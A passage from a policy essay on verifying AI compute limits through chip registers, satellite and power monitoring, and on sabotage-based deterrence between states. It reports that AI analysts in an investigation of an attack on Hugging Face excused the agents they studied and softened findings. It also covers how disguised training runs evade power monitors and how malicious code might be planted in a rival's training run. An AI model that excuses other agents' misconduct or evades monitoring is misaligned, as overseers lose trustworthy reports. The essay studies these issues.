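| Location and amount of compute | Satellite images, power lines, permits, chip sales | Small or disguised sites, exact types of chip |
| Training runs | Heat and power use, informants, intercepted messages | What the run is for and how well it is going |
| Capabilities | Tests of published models, informants, network intelligence | Unreleased models |
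| Safety measures | Published policies, informants | Whether staff follow the policies |
| Intentions | Informants, intercepted messages | Plans that leaders keep to themselves or later change |

### Buildings, power and chips

Large data centres are easy to study from public information, at least in the United States. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI estimates their computing power from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and satellite and aerial pictures of cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power a building can use.

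Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a directory entry updated in September 2026, puts a Nebraska site at 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. The entry names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. Outsiders can estimate a site's capacity without being sure who uses it, even in an open country.

Power alone is a poor guide to compute, because chips keep getting more efficient. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will reach 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2028, increasing its power by two-thirds and more than quadrupling its compute. To detect most of that growth in compute, an observer would also need to know which chips the site uses.

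Thermal images can show whether a finished data centre is running. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu, which sells such images, offers a resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night. SatVu says a future fleet of satellites could photograph a site up to 20 times a day. Both figures are the company's own claims. Thermal images also do not show whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers.

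In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues judge that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

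At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100 chips need 70 megawatts before cooling, and supplying that much power takes large transmission lines. A state could bury the lines, but satellite pictures would show the digging. It could also hide the chips in a factory that already used a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to places such as aluminium smelters.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a frontier-scale data centre under the sea could escape detection completely once it was running. Satellites would be much more likely to detect it during construction or maintenance, if they were watching the yards that build such structures and the ships that lay cables. An underground site would be easier to maintain and to disguise during construction, but it might be easier to find afterwards.

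Investigators can use chip sales to check on a rival without finding its buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) counts 20.2 million chips produced, apparently worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. According to the paper, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, though perhaps not impossible.

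Smuggling makes chip sales records less reliable for China in particular. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into the country. The low end of that range would fill one very large data centre and the high end ten, so an observer relying on those records could be badly wrong about how many chips China has.

### Informants, networks and published models

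A large project needs construction workers, cooling technicians, suppliers and researchers, any of whom might talk about it even if the building is hidden. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could reveal a hidden site.

IFP wants American intelligence agencies to collect information on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leaders and computer systems. It proposes that a single organisation do this work and warn the government when Chinese AI poses an imminent risk. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this the agencies already do, but the proposal implies that IFP considers the present effort inadequate.

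China may find it easier to watch the United States than the reverse. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Arnold argues that American laboratories have lax security, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a state with few limits on counterintelligence. A leader that relied on spying on its rival might therefore be watched more closely than the rival is. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, such visibility makes restraint easier.

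Published models are direct evidence of capability, and anyone can test them. But a developer may have more capable models that it hasn't released, and American analysts will lose one of their best sources if Chinese companies keep more of their models internal.

Safety and intentions are the hardest to observe. A company's published policy does not prove that its staff follow it, and a technician who knows how many chips a site has may know nothing about the tests a model failed. The same cluster could train a model for hospitals or for war. A leader deciding whether to interfere most needs to know how capable the unreleased model is, whether its developers can control it and what their government plans to do with it, and even a perfect count of chips would not reveal these facts.

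### The observability objection

Arnold argues mainly against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. To time the sabotage correctly, states would need to know how close their rivals were to superintelligence, and he thinks the available signs are too unreliable for this.

Chips and data centres are visible, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which satellite pictures don't show. A breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence agency could collect and interpret the evidence. The work is also spread over many laboratories, some with several sites. Closer spying is provocative, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

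False alarms and missed advances could both be harmful. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistook this for a rush to build superintelligence, it might attack without cause. If the United States overlooked a powerful new Chinese model design, it might not react until China had won.

Arnold's best example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised the AI industry and senior American officials in January 2025. Scher and colleagues' figures in the MIRI proposal support him. They estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps). At the speed they assume, 1,000 H100 chips could do that in 47 days, and they are unsure whether anyone could detect a site of that size. But R1 was a near-frontier model, so it is better evidence that a rival can catch up unnoticed than that a rival could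 reach superintelligence unnoticed.

The MIRI team argues that frontier AI still needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. A state that knows where a rival's large clusters are can therefore estimate an upper limit on what that rival can train, even if it knows nothing about the rival's algorithms.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this limit weakens with time. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and fewer than 4,000 in three. They therefore also want to ban research that makes training more efficient.

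The objection matters less for enforcing a limit on compute than for sabotaging a project just before it becomes dangerous. To enforce a limit, an observer mainly has to count chips, which is hard but possible. Chip counts are a poor guide to how far a project has got, which a leader would have to know to time the sabotage.

### What stronger AI adds

AI can help analysts work through large amounts of evidence. A leader could use it to compare pictures of every large building in a country with shipping, electricity and sales records, and to translate intercepted messages. This might alert analysts to a suspicious site months earlier, but only if the relevant evidence had been collected.

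The investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 shows a risk of relying on AI to interpret evidence. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, plus about 1,300 transcripts as long as roughly 10,000 novels, so they used AI to analyse the material, at a cost of $400,000. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, reports that the AI analysts sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying and excused their actions. One analyst did not clearly identify malicious conduct, and another suggested that its own account might already be too harsh.

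METR noticed these errors, and its investigators could hardly have read everything without AI. But they had OpenAI's cooperation and extensive records. An agency studying a foreign laboratory would have only fragments of information, some of which the rival might have planted. Arnold expects AI to make such deception more convincing, so progress in AI could help rivals hide their programmes as well as help agencies detect them.

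A leader might also use stronger AI to break into a rival's network and gather new evidence. IFP reports that the cyber capabilities of AI double about every five months. Neither this trend nor the attack on Hugging Face shows that a leader could reliably get into a defended laboratory, since a secret military project would be much better protected. Success on a simulated network would not show this unless the test included alert defenders who could cut off machines, change access rights and plant false data.

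A leader would also need to stay inside the network for as long as the project lasted, and one discovery could end its access. The rival would use AI for defence, too. If capabilities double every five months, a seven-month lead would make the leader's AI about 2.6 times as capable as the rival's. This is a real advantage, but the defenders know their own systems and can keep the most sensitive work on computers with no outside connection.

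### The MIRI agreement

If a rival consents, inspectors can look inside its buildings. Scher and colleagues published a full draft of an agreement for this purpose in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The ban would already cover training a model like R1, so it would halt frontier training rather than just slow it.

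The agreement would first require countries to register their chips. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, move it to a declared site if necessary and report its location, type and serial numbers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach the ban's threshold. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could report a chip as broken and then secretly repair it.

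The largest sites come first in the MIRI timetable:

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Under monitoring by | Time needed to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The last column shows why the order matters. A site with 1,000 chips could finish a banned run at about the time inspectors were due to arrive, while the biggest sites could finish one within a morning. Much of the security in the first days would therefore come from preparation before the agreement took effect.

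New chips are easier to track than old ones, because a few companies dominate production. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. China's growing chip industry is the main complication, because inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

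Guarding a declared site needs little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves as highly feasible within two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms.

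### Checking what the chips are doing

A register does not show how a country uses its chips. The MIRI agreement would require operators to declare their workloads, and inspectors would rerun some of them to check whether the results matched. Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips, since current training methods need much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

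Electricity use could provide an independent check. During training, many chips compute at high power, then use less while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) warned that power monitoring alone could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody had published its false-alarm rate. Three studies have since begun to fill this gap.

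In September, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reported a test on a single H200 chip. Software used five-second recordings of the chip's power draw to distinguish training from ordinary use and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were new to it. When the researchers disguised training in four ways, an improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time.

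In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulations to test how well a power meter outside a datacentre could detect AI training. With five minutes of data, the meter identified at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way, with a 0.1 percent false alarm rate.

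In small-scale training, the disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent, so a 30-day run would take 58 to 110 days on the same chips. Some other computing tasks have a similar rhythm and can set off false alarms. The bigger weakness is that Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of cheating. The inspector first records the chip doing its declared work, then looks for anything different. On one chip, the monitor found all 188 episodes of hidden training that could be scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But if the operator corrupts the initial recording, the monitor can miss training without any sign of failure, so inspectors would have to supervise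 that recording closely.

At a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once, which should reveal a large training run because it uses thousands of chips together. Nobody has yet tested this at scale. The model on Kimpson's chip was also tiny by current standards, and the tests did not include reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task. This may look much like answering customers.

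Distinguishing training from use will matter less if existing models become able to do AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They warn that the later an agreement begins, the more inspectors will have to know about what models are being asked to do.

### What works today

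Inspectors could start with ordinary tools, but the checks that reveal least about a company's secrets are the least developed. IFP wrote in August 2026 that none of the main technologies for verifying compute use was mature and that barely 50 people worldwide were working on them.

| Method | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip registers, inspectors and cameras | Usable now if governments consent |
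| Tracking new chips from the factory | Feasible, but needs access to manufacturers |
| Power meters | Tested on single chips and in simulations of a whole site |
| Rerunning declared work without seeing its contents | No mature system |
| Secure monitoring built into chips | Perhaps two to five years of development |
| AI inspectors | A proposal without a mature system |
| Whistleblower channels | Usable now, though legal protection is incomplete |

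AI inspectors are meant to check companies without exposing their secrets. An inspector would examine a company's confidential records, report only an agreed fact, such as whether the company had broken a limit, and then lose its memory of everything else. Both sides would have to trust the same system and be sure that nobody had tampered with it. The analysts in the Hugging Face investigation were overly charitable, which suggests that AI inspectors should start with narrow questions whose answers people can check, such as how many operations a training run used, and leave judgements about intent to humans.

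Whistleblowers can reveal facts that no instrument records, including an order to deceive the inspectors. The MIRI agreement would protect and reward them. Scher and colleagues note that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, so inspectors could interview many of them. Whistleblowing and interviews would probably work less well where a government can punish an informant's family. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, had not become law when IFP recommended it in August 2026.

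### How many missing chips would matter

Inspectors will never find every chip, so they need to know how many they can afford to miss. The number of H100s needed for a secret run is

*N* = *C*/(*rT*),

where *C* is the size of the run in FLOP, *r* is the speed of one chip and *T* is the length of the run in seconds. In the MIRI proposal, 100,000 H100s perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 10,000 seconds, so *r* is about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Suppose that a frontier run takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and that the rival expects to keep it secret for 100 days. Both figures are assumptions. The run then needs about 116,000 chips, while a run at the agreement's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs only 116.

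| National stock (H100-equivalents, invented) | Share needed for 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Share needed for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.6% | 0.012% |
| 2 million | 5.8% | 0.006% |
| 10 million | 1.2% | 0.001% |

If a country had 2 million chips and inspectors accounted for 95 percent of them, the missing 100,000 could complete the frontier run in 116 days. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves about a million chips unaccounted for, which is also about 5 percent of the total produced. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners, and some may be old or broken, but sales records alone are not accurate enough to rule out a secret frontier run. No register could be complete enough to rule out a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by counting chips.

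If the rival kept its 116,000 missing H100s at one site, they would draw 81 megawatts before cooling, and intelligence services would have a good chance of finding them. If it spread them over 116 sites of 1,000 chips, each site would be hard to find, but one discovery could expose the project. If inspectors had an independent 2 percent chance of finding each site, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be just under 10 percent. Training across so many sites would also be slower and harder. Inspectors would have to find a site early enough to stop the run, and a discovery on day 101 would be too late.

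Without further limits, the margin for error would shrink quickly, and even a very good register would soon miss too many chips. If a country's compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a stock of 2 million chips would become 8 million in a year. If better algorithms also cut the requirement to a third, a model as capable as the one in the example would need only about 39,000 chips, or 0.5 percent of the new stock, compared with 5.8 percent of the old. The register would have to be 12 times as accurate to give the same assurance. The MIRI agreement would allow limits on chip production and ban research into more efficient training.

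## Whether threats of sabotage lead to escalation or stalemate

A country that admits inspectors knows roughly what they will see. If a leader instead searches for hidden chips without consent, using AI its rival cannot match, the rival may think the leader is preparing to dominate. It may then launch what political scientists call a preventive attack, striking now because it expects the leader to be too strong later.

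### Promises that a stronger state could break

War is destructive, so two states that agreed on their chances of winning could both do better by dividing what they want in those proportions. In an example from *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, one state has an 80 percent chance of beating another, so a deal could give it roughly 80 percent of what is at stake. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational states may still fight. They hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, and they cannot bind themselves to keep a deal.

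Powell (2006) traced preventive wars and preemptive attacks (those meant to forestall an attack that seems imminent) to the same commitment problem, which is worst when shifts in power are large and rapid.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader and a rival dispute something worth 100, of which 10 comes this year and 90 in all later years. War costs each side 10 and settles the dispute for good. The rival has an even chance of winning a war this year, so fighting now is worth 40 to it. By next year the leader will have much stronger AI, and the rival's chance will fall to 10 percent. Fighting would then win the rival 9 on average, less than the war would cost it, so the leader will have no reason to leave it anything. The most the leader can give up now is this year's 10. The rival therefore does better by attacking, even though a permanent equal split would give each side 50.

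The leader would promise an equal split, but nothing would make it keep the promise next year. If the rival's chance of winning fell only to 45 percent, the rival would still get 30.5 in later years, because the leader would concede that much to avoid a fight. Adding this year's 10 gives the rival 40.5, slightly more than the 40 it could get from war, so peace can survive a small shift in power.

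A decisive strategic advantage would be a very large shift in the balance of power. If the United States gained one, its promise to leave China's government alone would have to hold even after it no longer needed China's agreement to anything.

### When a rival would strike

A simple rule captures the rival's choice. Let *s* be the chance that a strike succeeds, *f* the chance that the leader will otherwise dominate the rival, *L* the rival's loss if that happens, and *C* the cost of striking, including retaliation. A strike is better than doing nothing if

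*s* × *f* × *L* > *C*.

If *s* is 0.5, *L* is 100 and the cost of a strike, *C*, is 10, a rival that sees a 30 percent chance of being dominated values a strike at 15, so striking is worthwhile. A rival that sees a 10 percent chance values it at only 5 and holds back. If the rival had to strike now or give up the option, it would strike whenever it put the chance above 20 percent.

But the rival may be able to wait. Suppose that within a year it will learn for certain whether the leader is about to dominate it. Waiting until then would let it avoid an unnecessary war, but only helps if a later strike would still work. A visible monitoring programme could make waiting a worse option. A system that can find hidden data centres might also find missile submarines, which would make the rival more afraid. It might also detect preparations for sabotage, so that a strike next year would probably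 fail.

| | Fear of domination | Chance that a strike works next year | Value of striking now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring programme | 10% | 50% | −5 | 4 |
| Programme announced, rival can still strike later | 30% | 50% | 5 | 12 |
| Programme announced, window closing | 30% | 10% | 5 | 0 |

In the middle row, the rival is frightened enough to strike but does better by waiting. It attacks at once only if it also expects to lose the ability to attack. When its fear is 30 percent, that means expecting an attack next year to have less than about a 27 percent chance of success. A leader could therefore reduce the danger by building a system that counts chips but cannot track submarines or saboteurs, and by letting the rival's experts confirm those limits. Hiding the programme would avoid alarming the rival at first, but a leak could frighten it more than an announcement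 would have.

A loss of 10 is low for an attack on a nuclear power. If the attacker stood to lose 60, even a rival certain of being dominated would hold back, because a strike with an even chance of success would prevent a loss of only 50 on average. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless computing. They also expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might accept the risk of nuclear war if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

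*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why fear of disaster restrains states less in an AI race than in a nuclear standoff. In its nuclear model, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π,

where *I* is the cost of attacking, *D* the damage from retaliation and π the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, the prize must exceed about 122 when the strike works nine times in ten, and 9,100 when it works one time in ten. A state that waits is safe because its enemy makes the same calculation. In the paper's model of an AI race, a state that waits can still perish in a disaster its rival causes. Its own restraint does not protect it, so a larger expected disaster gives it no extra reason to hold back.

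### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If a state could reliably disable a rival's dangerous project, it could safely wait. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would use this ability to deter a race. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, also recommends keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening America's AI industry.

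Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes the position of the great powers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A state that fully automates AI research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. It could then dominate its rivals if it kept control of the resulting AI, or endanger everyone if it lost control. Either prospect gives its rivals a strong motive for sabotage. They also have the means, because frontier AI needs huge data centres that give off a lot of heat, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply chain for chips is fragile. Protecting all this would take so much time and effort that a state that tried would fall behind its competitors.

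Rivals could choose from an escalation ladder, a list of hostile steps in order of severity: spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney adds the use of nuclear weapons, including an explosion high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the United States. He thinks each step is much less likely than the milder ones.

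The strike rule shows why a state would usually start low on the escalation ladder. The table again assumes a loss of 100 from domination, and its other values are invented.

| Step | Chance of success | Cost to the attacker | Best choice when the fear of domination is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 20% | 2 | 10 to 40% |
| Physical sabotage | 40% | 10 | 40 to 80% |
| Missile strike | 80% | 42 | Above 80% |

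Now suppose that better security cuts the chance of success to 5 percent for cyberattacks and 10 percent for physical sabotage. The rival then does nothing until its fear reaches 40 percent, but it turns to missiles at 53 percent instead of 80. Better security prevents many small attacks but makes a large one more likely if relations become very bad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence to racing but share this worry. They think that if AI projects became immune to hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that this would be dangerously unstable.

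Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect the situation to be stable if states leave it alone. They recommend that governments:

- discuss which AI activities would provoke sabotage, and tie these thresholds to concrete security interests;
- explain their escalation ladders to one another;
- avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a grave escalation;
- let others verify where chips are and what data centres are doing, for example with AI-assisted inspections.

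MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. But Hendrycks and Khoja stress that under MAIM a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone, and they compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can build something more reliable.

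### Unclear thresholds

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr see no obvious point at which a state should attack. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats their warning that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a leader could advance in steps too small for any one to justify an attack.

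Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the original paper names a threshold, which is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. They also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a very destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian drones and jets near NATO countries. Nobody knows exactly what would make NATO shoot one down, but he expects that Russia would be bolder if it were sure it would go unpunished.

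But automating research is a gradual change inside a company, not an openly hostile act like shutting down a power grid. METR already attributes much of Anthropic's recent speed-up to help from AI, and outsiders would struggle to tell when help had become full automation. A rival that followed the strike rule strictly would consider only its total fear, so it would respond to many small steps as it would to one big one. Real leaders would also have to justify an attack to their allies and their public, which is harder when nothing dramatic has happened.

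David Abecassis of MIRI has a different objection to this threshold. He thinks AI that improves itself might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest this would take months to years. If Abecassis is right, they would set thresholds further from the danger, but states would then need inspections to tell whether a rival had crossed them.

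### Sabotage that delays too little

A state loses its superintelligence project whether it gives the project up or rivals destroy it, so Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 20, and sabotage has a chance *q* of ending it. Trying is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 20, so the state gives up only if *q* is above 80 percent. If successful sabotage also did other damage worth 30, the threshold would fall to about 62 percent. To deter a state, sabotage must therefore be either very likely to end the project or damaging in other ways, and the most damaging attacks are the most likely to start a war.

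Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even against a state that carries on developing AI. The state would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow its research. It might choose less provocative methods, such as keeping people in charge of AI research. If it refused all talks and kept fortifying its data centres, its rivals would at least learn that it was determined to dominate. These are good arguments that sabotage would slow a race, but weaker arguments that it would prevent one. Fortification is also an unreliable sign of a wish to dominate, since a state might fortify its data centres simply because others keep attacking them.

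Delay also depends on whether the saboteurs can strike again. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a scenario much like MAIM, which they call Threat of Sabotage. They ask whether repeated sabotage is possible, since each attack reveals a weakness that the target can repair. Delaney suggests a form of sabotage whose effects might last longer. China could plant hidden malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the model in its armed forces, where trust in the model would matter most.

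### Dispersed and hidden projects

Wildeford and Delaney expect states to protect their AI by spreading training across many sites, building underground or moving work after an attack. Mazarr thinks the threat of sabotage is already not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI development is currently concentrated. The largest data centres are difficult to bury, and a state that stopped to fortify or scatter them would fall behind its competitors. A saboteur might not need to hit hundreds of sites if damaging a few would stop the largest training run. This reply is sound for now, but it gets weaker if better algorithms let developers train strong models on fewer chips. A defender of the proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, accepts that these conditions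 may change and says states should then deliberately keep their AI projects vulnerable, for instance by agreeing to keep computing power in a few large sites.

States would also have to find the right moment to strike, which is the observability problem that Arnold raised in AI Frontiers. Hendrycks and Khoja rightly say that poor information would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, but a policy of attacking at a threshold relies more on good information than a policy of restraint does. Bombing a data centre by mistake starts a conflict, whereas a government that mistakenly holds back can reconsider later, unless its rival is very close to success.

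The right level of security may also be hard to find. Barnett and Scher explain that projects would need enough protection to keep their models from terrorists, but little enough that foreign governments could still watch and disrupt the projects. No company would want its most valuable asset within reach of Chinese or American hackers, who could use any model they stole. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article regards theft by a rival state as a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. But theft also gives a second developer a dangerous model, which matters a great deal if the main fear is loss of control.

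### Retaliation

In a nuclear standoff, each side can be almost certain that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could be as sure of retaliating with AI, or even of knowing who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because a state can use sabotage to stop a project without having been attacked first, and the prospect of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

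This does not address retaliation against the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if American officials expected this, they would not take China's threats of sabotage seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American threat to show that vague thresholds can deter. If the threat has protected the power grid, it could also protect an American AI project from Chinese sabotage.

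Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war. Sabotage would then look like self-defence. This would lower *C* in the strike rule, because allies would condemn the saboteur less and the target would find it harder to justify a severe response. Governments do not yet hold this view. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people consider AI training legitimate and missile strikes on data centres outrageous.

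A state could also start with a mild attack and see how its rival responds. Delaney thinks gradual escalation could show that China was serious and leave time for a settlement. It would also give the United States time to repair its defences and prepare a response, so China would accept a lower chance of success in return for a lower risk of war.

### More than two players

Most of the debate concerns China and the United States. Russia has nuclear weapons and skilled hackers but no leading AI industry, and Delaney thinks it has more reason for sabotage than China does because it cannot catch up in any other way. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that such a state might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' AI. They blame the race for this danger and expect clearer thresholds and inspections to reduce it.

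However, the threat of sabotage is hardly mutual if one side has few valuable AI projects to lose. The United States could not deter Russia by threatening Russian data centres and would have to threaten something else, which would quickly take the dispute beyond AI.

More players also make an attack more likely. If each of five states had an independent 10 percent chance of attacking a leading project, the chance of at least one attack would be 41 percent. A third country might disguise its sabotage as Chinese, and Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make this easier. A government that wants to retaliate needs to know who attacked, even though, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would be behind it. A wrong guess could start a war between two countries that had both kept to the agreed limits.

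### One estimate of the odds

Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone, by multiplying the probabilities of three steps. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets there first. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If those attacks happen, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

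His figures also imply a 17 percent chance that China's attacks cause serious delay and the United States does not back down. This outcome need not mean war, but it is the most dangerous one. By these numbers, sabotage leads to restraint in three cases for every two in which it leads to open confrontation. The figures are one analyst's judgements, and he points out that the steps affect each other. China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to hit back hard.

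### Conditions for a stalemate

A stalemate is a lasting situation in which each side can stop the other from pulling ahead. Barnett and Scher say a stalemate depends on three things: how well states can see each other's AI projects, how well they can sabotage them, and the breakout time, meaning how long a state needs to secretly get from the permitted level of AI to a dangerous one. Rivals have to detect and stop a breakout within this time. If detection takes three months and a response takes two, a breakout time of 12 months leaves them seven months to spare, but four months is too short.

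Breakout times will probably shrink. In Gan's model of two countries, a follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 two years into a pause. A response that takes five months in all would then have less than a month to spare. Countries could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories. But Barnett and Scher warn that once AI systems can do AI research, a breakout might be quick even with few chips. States might then have to delete those systems, and would find it hard to prove they had kept no copies.

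The escalation ladder needs small steps, so that a government can respond to a minor violation without starting a war. Each side also needs a way to de-escalate, such as an agreed procedure for restarting a project after inspectors have visited.

Barnett and Scher rate the dangers of this scenario and three others:

| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
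|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Little government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |

They work for MIRI and favour a halt, so others might rate sabotage less favourably. They see it as safer than a national race in two respects and no worse in the others. One of their main concerns is that a stalemate would last only while states could see and sabotage each other's projects, and they find it hard to predict whether states will be able to do either. They think even a lasting stalemate would not be safe enough, because states that had stopped trying to dominate each other might still rush to develop AI for profit and lose control of it.

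### Conditions for escalation

The strike rule points to escalation when a rival expects a large and sudden loss of power, can still prevent it by force, and thinks it soon won't be able to. Both sides must also see compromise as worse than a fight. Wildeford and Delaney fear that domestic politics could cause this, because American leaders who slowed down under a Chinese threat would seem to be giving in to blackmail.

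An unrelated crisis could leave a state with less to lose by striking a rival's AI sites. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI sites would seem much less outlandish if fighting had already begun in Taiwan.

Mazarr doubts that states will suddenly lose power. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and its military use. He says most reports on Chinese thinking find no fear there of an approaching strategic defeat. This fits China's emphasis on wide adoption of AI and suggests that its fear of being dominated is still low. But that fear could rise quickly if the leading companies automated their research.

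### Reassurance and resilience

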